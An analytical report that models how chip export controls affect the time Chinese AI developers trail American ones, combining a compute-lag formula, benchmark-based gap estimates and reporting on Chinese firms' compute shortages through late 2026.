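A simple model roughly estimates how many months a chip shortage delays a developer. Suppose the leader's effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grows by a factor of g each year. A follower has 1/R of the leader's physical compute and the same algorithmic efficiency, and its effective compute grows at the same rate. Suppose also that developers with the same effective compute produce equally capable AI models.

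The follower's best model today then matches the one the leader had L years ago, when the leader's effective compute was R times smaller. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g^L in L years, so g^L = R. Taking logarithms gives the lag:

L = ln R / ln g

If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, so g is 15. A tenfold gap in chips then produces a lag of 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months, and a twentyfold gap produces a lag of about 13 months. By the same formula, a 7-month lag implies an effective gap of 15^(7/12), or about 5 times. If a developer has a tenth of the leader's chips and trails by only 7 months, it must be getting about twice as much out of each chip as the leader does.

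The growth rates are assumptions, and a fivefold annual increase may be too high for physical compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that OpenAI's spending was tripling each year. OpenAI told investors that its capacity in 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, three times as much as a year earlier. Physical compute can grow faster than either spending or power, because newer chips do more calculations per dollar and per watt. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to observe, since the leading developers keep most of their methods private. The table shows how the results change with slower growth.

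| Yearly growth: physical compute, efficiency | g | Lag with a tenfold gap | Lag with a twentyfold gap | Effective gap implied by a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times, 3 times | 15 | 10.2 months | 13.3 months | 4.9 times |
| 4 times, 3 times | 12 | 11.1 months | 14.5 months | 4.3 times |
| 3 times, 3 times | 9 | 12.6 months | 16.4 months | 3.6 times |
| 3 times, 2 times | 6 | 15.4 months | 20.1 months | 2.8 times |

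Slower growth makes the lag longer because the follower takes more time to grow by the same ratio. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a rougher rule, that ten times as much compute is worth one to two years. One year corresponds to a g of 10, which is within the table's range. Two years corresponds to a g of about 3.2, which would mean that methods were hardly improving if physical compute tripled every year.

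The formula so far assumes that the follower gets every new method as soon as the leader does. If methods reach the follower d years late and efficiency grows by a factor a each year, the follower's efficiency is lower by a factor of a^d. That has the same effect as multiplying the gap in chips by a^d, so the lag becomes:

L = (ln R + d ln a) / ln g

If efficiency triples each year and g is 15, a half-year delay adds 2.4 months to the lag with a tenfold gap, raising it from 10.2 to 12.6 months. The lag grows by less than half the length of the delay because the follower's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

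Some delay is hard to avoid when the leader keeps its methods secret until release. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that understood a rival's new method on release day would need a new training run, which might take three months. A follower can also be ahead on methods, which makes d negative. To offset a tenfold gap in chips, its methods would have to be ten times as efficient as the leader's, or about two years ahead at this rate of improvement.

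### Months rather than years

If the ratio of American to Chinese chips stays constant, so does the lag, however large the ratio is. If that ratio doubles from 6 to 12, as Rhodium Group expects with strict enforcement, the lag grows by about 3 months and then stays there. Each further doubling adds 3 months, or up to 5 at the slowest growth in the table. Interconnects found it surprising that the leading American companies' far larger resources had given them only small leads over open models, and suggested that performance may rise with the logarithm of compute. The formula contains a logarithm because compute grows by a multiple each year, which is a different reason, but the result is similar.

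The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the controls have slowed Chinese developers so far. Without the controls, they might have had between 10% more and nearly twice as much compute. At a g of 15, that would have shortened their lag by two weeks to three months, so most of a ten-month lag would have existed anyway. This estimate leaves out the controls on chipmaking tools, and it treats a thousand scattered chips as equal to a thousand in one cluster.

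Better methods also reduce the effect of a chip shortage. If a developer's physical compute grows 5 times a year and it loses half its chips, it needs about 5 months to return to its previous level of physical compute, but its effective compute recovers in about 3 months because its methods improve in the meantime.

The lag keeps widening only if the ratio keeps growing. Suppose that the leader's physical compute grows 5 times a year and methods stay equal:

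| Growth of the follower's physical compute | Months added to the lag each year |
|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 0 |
| 4 times a year | 1 |
| 2.5 times a year | 3 |
| No growth | 7 |

Even a developer that got no new chips would keep improving and would fall only about 7 months further behind each year, provided it still received new methods on time. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security described the same pattern to The Cipher Brief, saying that the compute needed to reach the frontier keeps rising while the compute needed to reach any given level keeps falling. He expects China to remain a fast follower if the United States keeps its lead in compute.

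The ratio seems to be growing. More than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and the share is rising, according to Epoch AI estimates in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that the time open models take to catch up has halved with each successive era of AI. If the ratio were constant and methods were equal, halving the lag would require g to rise from 15 to 225, which isn't plausible. If the finding is right, something besides the number of chips must be closing the gap.

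### Where the formula fails

The formula gives every follower a finite lag, however few chips it has, but some training runs may need a minimum number of chips in one place. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for at least one developer to match the American leaders. It judged that China could already match runs on 100,000 chips and might keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It expected concentrating chips this way to fail once a single frontier model takes millions of them, which could happen by 2030. A developer below such a threshold would have to wait until better methods lowered it, and the formula can't predict how long the wait would be.

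National compute ratios are also misleading when the two countries' chips are divided differently among companies. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied American developers together probably used less than half. Suppose China has a tenth of the American compute but spreads it over twice as many frontier developers. Each would have a twentieth of what its American counterpart has, and the expected lag would be 13 months rather than 10. If the Chinese government made companies pool their chips, the lag for the best Chinese model could shrink even if China got no more chips.

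If AI sped up AI research, the assumption of equal methods would no longer hold. A company with more chips can run more copies of its best model to do research, and that model is also better than its rivals'. If this doubled the leader's yearly efficiency growth from 3 times to 6 times while the follower's stayed at 3 times, the gap in effective compute would double every year even with the ratio of chips fixed. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains from such automation as maybe noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. If it does, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does now.

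### Why controls take time to work

Export controls stop new chips from arriving, but developers can still use the chips already in China. DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on H800s, 14 months after the United States banned sales of that chip to China. CSIS estimates that Chinese companies had 790,000 A800s and H800s in reserve from before the 2023 ban, more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of 237,000.

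When a complete ban takes effect, a developer has as many chips as it would have had without the ban. If its compute would otherwise have grown fivefold each year, after six months it has less than half the compute it would have had, and by the formula the ban has added about 4 months to its lag. After a year it has a fifth, and the added lag is about 7 months. A company that stockpiled a year's supply can delay these effects by continuing to install chips as planned for a year, so companies that expect a ban have good reason to buy early.

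The lifetime of chips matters more once supply has stopped. When a developer's compute triples every year, chips more than two years old make up only a ninth of the total, so losing them as they wear out makes little difference. Without new chips, the whole stock ages together. If chips work for five years, the last A100s that Chinese companies bought before October 2022 will wear out in late 2027. From then on, the compute of a developer that depended on them would shrink rather than just stop growing.

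Training adds a delay, because a model released today reflects the chips its developer had months ago. Suppose a Chinese developer loses its rented chips on 17 February 2027, when the November rule's grace period for existing operators ends. If its next big training run would have taken three months, the first missing or weaker model would have been due in mid-May. The lost experiments would affect models released later still. Chinese models released in the winter of 2026–27 will therefore provide very little evidence of whether the rule works.

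## How far behind are Chinese models, and has the gap followed the controls?

Most estimates that combine many tests put the best Chinese models of 2026 four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary partly because the gap differs by model and kind of task, and partly because analysts define it differently.

### Ways to measure a gap

Several of these estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Analysts can use an index like this to report the gap as a difference in score, as the months since a frontier model had a matching score, or as the time between trend lines fitted to the scores.

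The gap in points and the lag in months can disagree widely. Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points and four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. But it also found that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months.

Part of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher at least 5% of the time. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher would raise the lag to six months. The frontier had also been rising unusually fast. It gained more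 than 11 points between October 2025 and April 2026, or about 21 a year, and at that rate it would gain 8 points in less than five months.

Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, shows how much the definition matters. It scored 151.0 in Epoch AI's September data, which gives these gaps:

| Definition | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in score on release day | GPT-5.4 Pro | 7.6 points |
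| Difference in score three days later | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10.7 points |
| Time since the release of the last frontier model it beat | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 6.4 months |
| Time since a frontier model first beat it | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| The same, if Gemini 3 Pro counts as a tie | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Time since the frontier's trend line reached its score | 31 August 2025 | 7.6 months |

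The trend line gives the longest lag because it runs through the scores of new frontier models on their release days. Between releases, the best score stays flat while the line keeps rising. In early November 2025, the best model scored 150.3, while the line had reached 153.6. A trend line is less sensitive to when companies release models, but it smooths over sudden changes.

All of these lags are backward-looking. A forward-looking gap is the time a follower will need to reach today's frontier, and it is longer than the backward-looking lag if the follower improves more slowly than the leader. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when it came out in July. But the same analysis projected that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched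 in April 2026, until March 2027, a forward-looking gap of 11 months. That projection relies on an estimated ECI score for Mythos Preview.

### What the evaluations found

Epoch AI also compared the best Chinese model with the best American one for each day from 2023 to December 2025, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from 4 to 14. The 14-month figure dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so the extremes depend heavily on release dates. With September's scores, the same method puts Kimi K3 a little over four months behind on its release day, near the bottom of the range.

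The gap between Chinese and American models is close to the gap between open and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the leading American ones do not. The match isn't exact, since Alibaba withholds the weights of some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max.

The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind, with performance similar to GPT-5's. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

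p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

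CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800:

- Difference in ability: 1260 − 800 = 460 points.
- Number of triplings: 460 / 200 = 2.3.
- Ratio of the odds: 3^2.3 = 12.5.

GPT-5.5 therefore had about 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro would solve a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 would solve it 93% of the time (odds of 12.5 to 1). In a later report, CAISI describes the scale as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points, which would make the ratio about 14. The threefold figure seems to be rounded down from 3.16, the square root of ten.

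A single ability score doesn't show how much the gap varies by subject. V4 Pro solved 32% of CAISI's hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5, but almost matched it in mathematics. The overall gap would probably have been smaller if mathematics had counted for more and hacking for less. In an earlier evaluation, CAISI (2025) found a similar pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025. The model narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test but solved 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, against 73.5% for GPT-5.

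The lag was shorter for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar result for cybersecurity in its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

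The institute also had models attack simulated company networks, which takes many steps in sequence. On one network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it was new, so V4 Pro lagged there by more than the headline range. The institute considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. It also warns against applying the result to other abilities.

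Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a preliminary cybersecurity evaluation but was still well behind the frontier. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it in July on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning software flaws into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models gained full control of the target program in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 never did. On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

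The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, but CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57% on the same benchmark earlier in July. K3 came out more than three months after Mythos Preview and scored much lower, so its lag on this kind of task was more than three months.

### Public and private tests

Chinese models do better on the tests their developers choose to report than on CAISI's. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models released two months before it, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit the result. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both less than three months old at the time. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 60%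 for the older Opus 4.6.

Håvard Ihle's estimates show the same split, with a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. A developer can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises its score without improving its other work as much. Epoch AI gives this as a plausible reason why its own four-month figure may understate the gap.

Private tests can also involve different kinds of work, so training on public benchmarks may not explain the whole difference. CAISI's hacking challenges are public, yet V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by more on them (39 percentage points) than on the private PortBench (34 points). Long tasks that require planning and tool use seem to be difficult for Chinese models whether the test is public or private.

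The choice of test also affects whether the gap appears to be closing. Cloutier and colleagues used different benchmarks for each era and timed how long open models took to match an early closed model. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. In the current era, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. By contrast, Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose slightly, from three months (January 2023 to October 2025) to four months (early 2026). Cloutier and colleagues measured how quickly others copy a breakthrough, while Epoch AI's average also counts the progress that closed developers make in the meantime. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's best public model, on Cloutier and colleagues' own benchmarks, but the researchers still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

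### Why percentage gaps mislead

Stanford University, Bloomberg Intelligence and Chinese media have reported much smaller gaps, with the best Chinese models only slightly behind in percentage terms. Such figures can be accurate and still hide a lag of many months. No model can score above 100% on a test, so once the trailing model scores in the nineties, the leading one can score only slightly higher, however much better it is.

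CAISI's formula shows the effect. The table assumes that GPT-5.5 always has 12.5 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a task, and changes only how hard the task is:

| V4 Pro's success rate | GPT-5.5's success rate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 10 |
| 10% | 58% | 48 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 96% | 99.7% | 4 |

The same difference in ability can produce a score gap of 48 points or 4, depending on the test, and the gap shrinks on very hard tests as well as very easy ones. In CAISI's actual results, both models scored 96% on a set of university-run contest problems for school students. The models could be equally good, or the test could be too easy to show a difference between them.

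Another problem with percentage differences between index scores is that an index's zero point is arbitrary. Kimi K3's ECI score of 157.3 is only 3% below Fable 5's 162.5, but if Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same gap would be 8%. The 5.2-point gap equals more than four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

### The picture in late November 2026

In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The gap had looked much smaller in July. Using the July version of the index, scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, or 2.9 months by trend lines. Those trend lines projected Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. On the ECI, scaling01 found a gap about three times as long and no sign of the lines crossing.

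Artificial Analysis has changed its method since then, so the July and November scores are not on the same scale. Some of the apparent widening may come from the new method rather than from newer American models. The scores depend on which tests Artificial Analysis chooses and how it weights them. In July, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the total. Converting the current 18-point gap into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 47 under the present method.

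### The lag beside the dates of the controls

The ECI is the longest consistent series to compare with the export controls. The table uses Epoch AI's September scores and frontier trend lines. Each model listed was the best Chinese model in the data when it came out.

| Chinese model | Released | Months behind the frontier's trend line | Most recent major change in the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
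| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 11 | H800 sales banned, October 2023 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7 | No change |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, December 2024 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4 | Licence requirement for the H20, April 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 7 | H20 sales allowed again, summer 2025 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 8 | Case-by-case review for the H200, January 2026 |
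| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5 | No change |

The lag fell from 11 months to 2 in the 15 months after the H800 ban. If the controls worked quickly and nothing else mattered, it would grow after each tightening and shrink after each relaxation. But DeepSeek could keep using the H800s it already had, and for R1 it copied a new approach, reasoning, that still took little compute compared with pretraining.

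The lag then grew for more than a year. This is consistent with the controls taking effect slowly, as older chips fell further behind and reinforcement learning began to take much more compute. The H20 decisions explain the growth less well, because it continued after sales were allowed to resume. The lag had shrunk by July 2026, although few H200s had reached China. By then Chinese companies were renting many more chips in South-east Asia. The blogger scaling01 suggests other causes, including distillation and American companies holding back their strongest models.

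Some of these movements may also be noise. Kimi K3's score has a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of three to seven months, while Kimi K2.6's interval corresponds to six to nine months. The 2024 figures are even less certain because the frontier was gaining only about 6 points a year, so a one-point error shifts the lag by two months.

The first controls can't be assessed this way because they date from October 2022, and Epoch AI's index has no measurements of the gap from before January 2023.

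### Three readings of a steady lag

Despite these swings, the lag has mostly stayed between four and eight months since mid-2025, a pattern that people with opposing views of the controls can each explain.

Smuggling and the high prices of restricted chips in China suggest that the controls do limit Chinese developers. Companies would have little reason to rely on smuggled chips or pay those prices if they could easily get the computing power they wanted. This is evidence against the view that Chinese developers have enough chips and trail because they have less money or because new methods take time to copy.

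Another reading is that the controls keep China from catching up. A follower can see which ideas worked, so without the controls the lag might have disappeared. But the estimates of lost compute in the previous sections explain only two weeks to three months of the lag. For the controls to explain all of it, the loss would have to be much larger than estimated, or have effects that the simple lag formula misses, such as keeping developers from gathering enough chips in one place.

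The controls might also take away a lot of computing power, which Chinese developers then recover through leaks, including smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. In that case, a steady lag would mean that enforcement was weak, and the lag should grow if Washington closes the leaks. The November 2026 rule on rented chips is the first large test of that prediction, though its effect on models will take months to appear.

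These readings can each be partly true. We can't distinguish between them from a steady lag, because under the lag formula the lag stays steady whenever the ratio of American to Chinese compute is constant, whatever caused that ratio.

### Why there is no clean comparison

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers would need to compare China with a similar country that faced none, and there isn't one. France faces no controls, but in April 2026 the best model from its leading developer, Mistral AI, scored 142.5 on the ECI, against 151.0 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The American companies Meta and xAI can buy any chips they can afford, but in July 2026 their best models scored about 154, below Kimi K3's 157.3. These cases show that free access to chips isn't enough to reach the frontier, but not how Moonshot or DeepSeek would have done with the same access, because the companies also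 differ in money, staff and strategy.

Comparing China before and after each rule doesn't solve the problem either. Companies stockpiled chips before the bans, so the effects of one rule overlap with the next. The comparison also picks up other changes, such as the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024. They more than doubled the frontier's yearly gain on the ECI, so a given difference in score now represents fewer months.

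If chips meant for China went to American developers instead, the controls may also have sped up progress on the American models that Chinese models are compared with. A full comparison would therefore require estimating how both countries' models would have developed without the controls.

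## Have chip shortages delayed Chinese models?

Chip shortages have limited how many users Chinese developers could serve, as Moonshot has said publicly. The evidence that shortages delayed models is weaker, since it comes mostly from unnamed people, who often mention other causes too. The delays that companies expect from the November 2026 rule on rented chips haven't happened yet.

### DeepSeek's postponed model

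DeepSeek planned to release R2, the successor to its R1 reasoning model, in May 2025, but missed that date. In June The Information, a technology news site, reported, citing two unnamed people, that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, wasn't satisfied with R2's performance. techpartner.news' *DeepSeek R2 launch stalled as CEO baulks at progress* gives this as the reason for the delay. The Decoder's *Deepseek's R2 is reportedly delayed as US export controls create a shortage* summarises the same report but attributes the delay to US export controls, which had made Nvidia's H20 chip scarce in China.

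Other explanations followed. In July Mint, again citing The Information, reported that DeepSeek was holding the model back to avoid slow service. In August the Financial Times reported that persistent technical trouble in training R2 on Huawei's chips was the main cause. It cited three unnamed people, according to *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025). In November a Wall Street Journal article in Mint, also citing unnamed people, attributed the delay to a shortage of chips.

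These accounts could all be true. Failed training on Huawei's chips would have left DeepSeek with a weaker model than it wanted, and a shortage of Nvidia chips would have made it harder to start again. Beijing's own policy may have contributed to the delay along with American controls, since Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek also kept improving its existing model, R1. An update in late May brought it back in line with the top models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Decoder.

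### Limits on service

The evidence about Moonshot's trouble in 2025 is firmer, but the trouble affected its service, not a model release. Moonshot complained on X that Kimi K2 was slow a few days after launching it in July 2025. Mint linked such problems to the licence requirement that had stopped H20 sales in April. It judged that chips for serving models were the industry's bottleneck, because the best-funded Chinese developers were still starting training runs about as large as Western ones.

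That same month, Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told CNBC that his company had enough computing power for the time being and didn't need to buy more H20 chips, according to Ta Nea's *Η Κίνα λανσάρει νέο μοντέλο Al με χαμηλότερο κόστος από το DeepSeek* (2025).

Moonshot ran short again a year later. It unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions two days later because demand had nearly reached its capacity. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than its American rivals, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). In October Moonshot apologised for limiting usage after it released an update, K3.1 Pro.

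K3's popularity explains part of the shortage. Requests ran far above Moonshot's forecasts, and the model is very large, so it takes a lot of computing power to serve. American developers, who can buy Nvidia's chips freely, have had outages too. Moonshot also had a reason to publicise the shortage, because a product that sells out looks attractive to investors. The company was seeking up to $2 billion in funding and preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to Business Standard's *Moonshot AI pauses Kimi subscriptions amid surging demand, IPO push*.

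Since mid-November 2026, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents that its chatbot will read. Unnamed people said it was moving computing power to training, according to *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. The new rule on rented chips probably didn't cause this. A year earlier, the Financial Times had reported that DeepSeek trained its models inside China on stockpiled Nvidia chips, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba и ByteDance натренировались тренировать передовые ИИ-модели в ЦОД Юго-Восточной Азии*.

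### Slower research and a missed date

The most direct evidence that shortages have delayed models comes from anonymous engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. According to Hindustan Times, they said that research, and especially the release of new models, had slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly because of a lack of computing capacity. The article does not name a delayed model or say how long any delay lasted.

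Moonshot's release dates don't show such a slowdown. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, each six months apart. This is only weak evidence against an effect, since a developer short of chips can keep to its schedule by training a smaller or weaker model.

Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late, but nobody has yet blamed chips for the missed date. Z.ai had planned to release it in November 2026, two unnamed people told Reuters. One of them attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times. That person mentioned chips only as a possible cause of further delay, saying that Z.ai had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year but that the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Training could also cause delays, because GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters,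 four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's latest release.

That latest release, GLM-5.4, came out on 23 November, in the month when Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and claims that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. Even if the claim is exaggerated, Z.ai was able to release an update without pretraining a new model. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max in the week that Washington announced the rule, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Both releases suggest that Chinese development has not stalled, but they show little about the rule's impact, because the companies must have done nearly all the work before it took effect.

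### What companies expect from the November rule

So far the rule has mainly disrupted plans for future computing capacity, and any delays to models are still forecasts. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. The Information reported that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

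The most severe forecast is Moonshot's, which Reuters got from one unnamed person who knows the company's operations. The person said Moonshot expects the usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. The person also estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around mid-2027, but this isn't separate evidence, since 12 months after K3 is July 2027.

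A training run takes twice as long on half the chips, so if Moonshot lost half its computing power, the interval between its models would probably double. But Moonshot may keep some of its access to computing power abroad, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security may license some of the data centres it uses.

Finding replacements will be difficult. Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data centre to rent clusters of 8,000 or more chips, mainly to serve users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Even if each chip counted as only one H100, a cluster that size would be more than ten times the rule's threshold, so the supplier would now need an American licence.

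On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of Tencent's next models, CNA reported. He expected the successor to Hy4, the latest model in the company's Hunyuan family, to take longer in the near term but didn't say how much longer.

A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, warned investors that the company might lower its capital spending and its target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. He did not announce any model delays. He expected cloud revenue growth of 30% to 45% in the next financial year and a return to above 50% in 2028. The rule may not be the only reason for caution. In the latest quarter, Alibaba's investments and other costs exceeded the cash from its operations by 34.5 billion yuan (about $5 billion), and its adjusted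 profit was well below forecasts.

Alibaba was already short of computing power before the rule. In September, Wu said that supply constraints were slowing its expansion, according to RTTNews' *Alibaba Unveils New AI Chip, Plans 20-Gigawatt Data Center Expansion* (2026).

### How far to trust the executives

Chinese executives increasingly say computing power is their main constraint. Wu expects it to be scarcest in China in 2027 and 2028. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, has said that the gap with American models may be widening.

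They have several reasons to emphasise a shortage. A start-up can cite one to explain why it needs more money, and a listed company can cite one to excuse weak results. Lau spoke after Tencent's revenue missed forecasts. Wu's company also designs AI chips, which become more valuable if Chinese customers can't get Nvidia's.

But executives also have reasons to play down a shortage. Admitting one can worry investors and customers, and it helps American officials argue that the controls work. Frank remarks can also disrupt fundraising. In July 2026 DeepSeek suspended a funding round days after comments about US–Chinese competition, widely attributed to Liang, went viral. The suspension was partly due to his frustration over online reports of what he had told investors, according to Fortune (2026).

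Tencent's warning is more credible because the company had repeatedly said, from 2023 to 2025, that it had enough chips for its own models. Its earlier statements appear in South China Morning Post's *Tencent can shoulder latest US tech export restrictions*, ServerNews and TMTPost:

| Date | What Tencent said about its chips |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | It had enough to develop Hunyuan |
| August 2025 | It had enough to train models for several years |
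| November 2025 | It had enough for its own use, but the shortage was limiting its cloud business |
| November 2026 | Its next model would probably take longer to train |

Tencent's spending suggests that, despite the earlier reassurances, it would have bought more AI chips if it could. In the third quarter of 2025, its capital spending fell 24% from a year earlier, to 13 billion yuan. Management attributed the fall to a change in the supply of AI chips, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*. Tencent may still have had enough chips for its existing plans.

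In November 2025 Nvidia disputed that China had a shortage at all, saying that Chinese industry had more than enough domestic AI chips. But Nvidia was lobbying for permission to sell more chips there, and its case was stronger if the controls seemed pointless. Michael Frank, who runs a company that analyses geopolitical risk, had less obvious reason to minimise the problem. Mint reported that, after a visit to China, he told the Wall Street Journal that AI researchers there felt they could get roughly 80% of the performance they would otherwise have had. His impression is second-hand and dates from a year before the new rule, but it suggests that shortages were a handicap Chinese developers could work around.

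### Why some companies are more exposed

The effect on each company depends on where it gets its chips and whether it can afford alternatives. Tencent rents chips abroad, including under a reported $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan, which Miller mentions in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*. Such contracts are easier to afford for Tencent, which earned 63.6 billion yuan (about $9.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 alone, than for Moonshot, which had raised a little over $5.5 billion in total by the time it released K3.

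Tencent has used some of that money to secure future supplies. The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) reports that Tencent's free cash flow was negative 69.1 billion yuan in the quarter, but would have been positive 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing power. Those payments therefore came to about 86 billion yuan ($13 billion), an amount few start-ups could pay in advance.

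Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, expects Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to cope best because they invested early in data centres and hardware inside China. He considers Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable because they would have to rent computing power from these larger rivals, according to The Straits Times. Moonshot may be a little less vulnerable than he suggests because Alibaba is one of its investors, but Alibaba expects to be short of computing power itself and has its own models to train.

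Alibaba's investments in China don't fully protect it from the rule. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Alibaba and Moonshot both rely more heavily than other Chinese developers on Nvidia chips abroad. His view is compatible with Ho's, because Alibaba may lose a lot of rented computing power and still be able to replace it more easily than Moonshot can.

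DeepSeek is much smaller than Alibaba but may lose less from the rule if it still does most of its training in China. But it remains exposed to the wider shortage. Ho said buyers like DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese-made chips.

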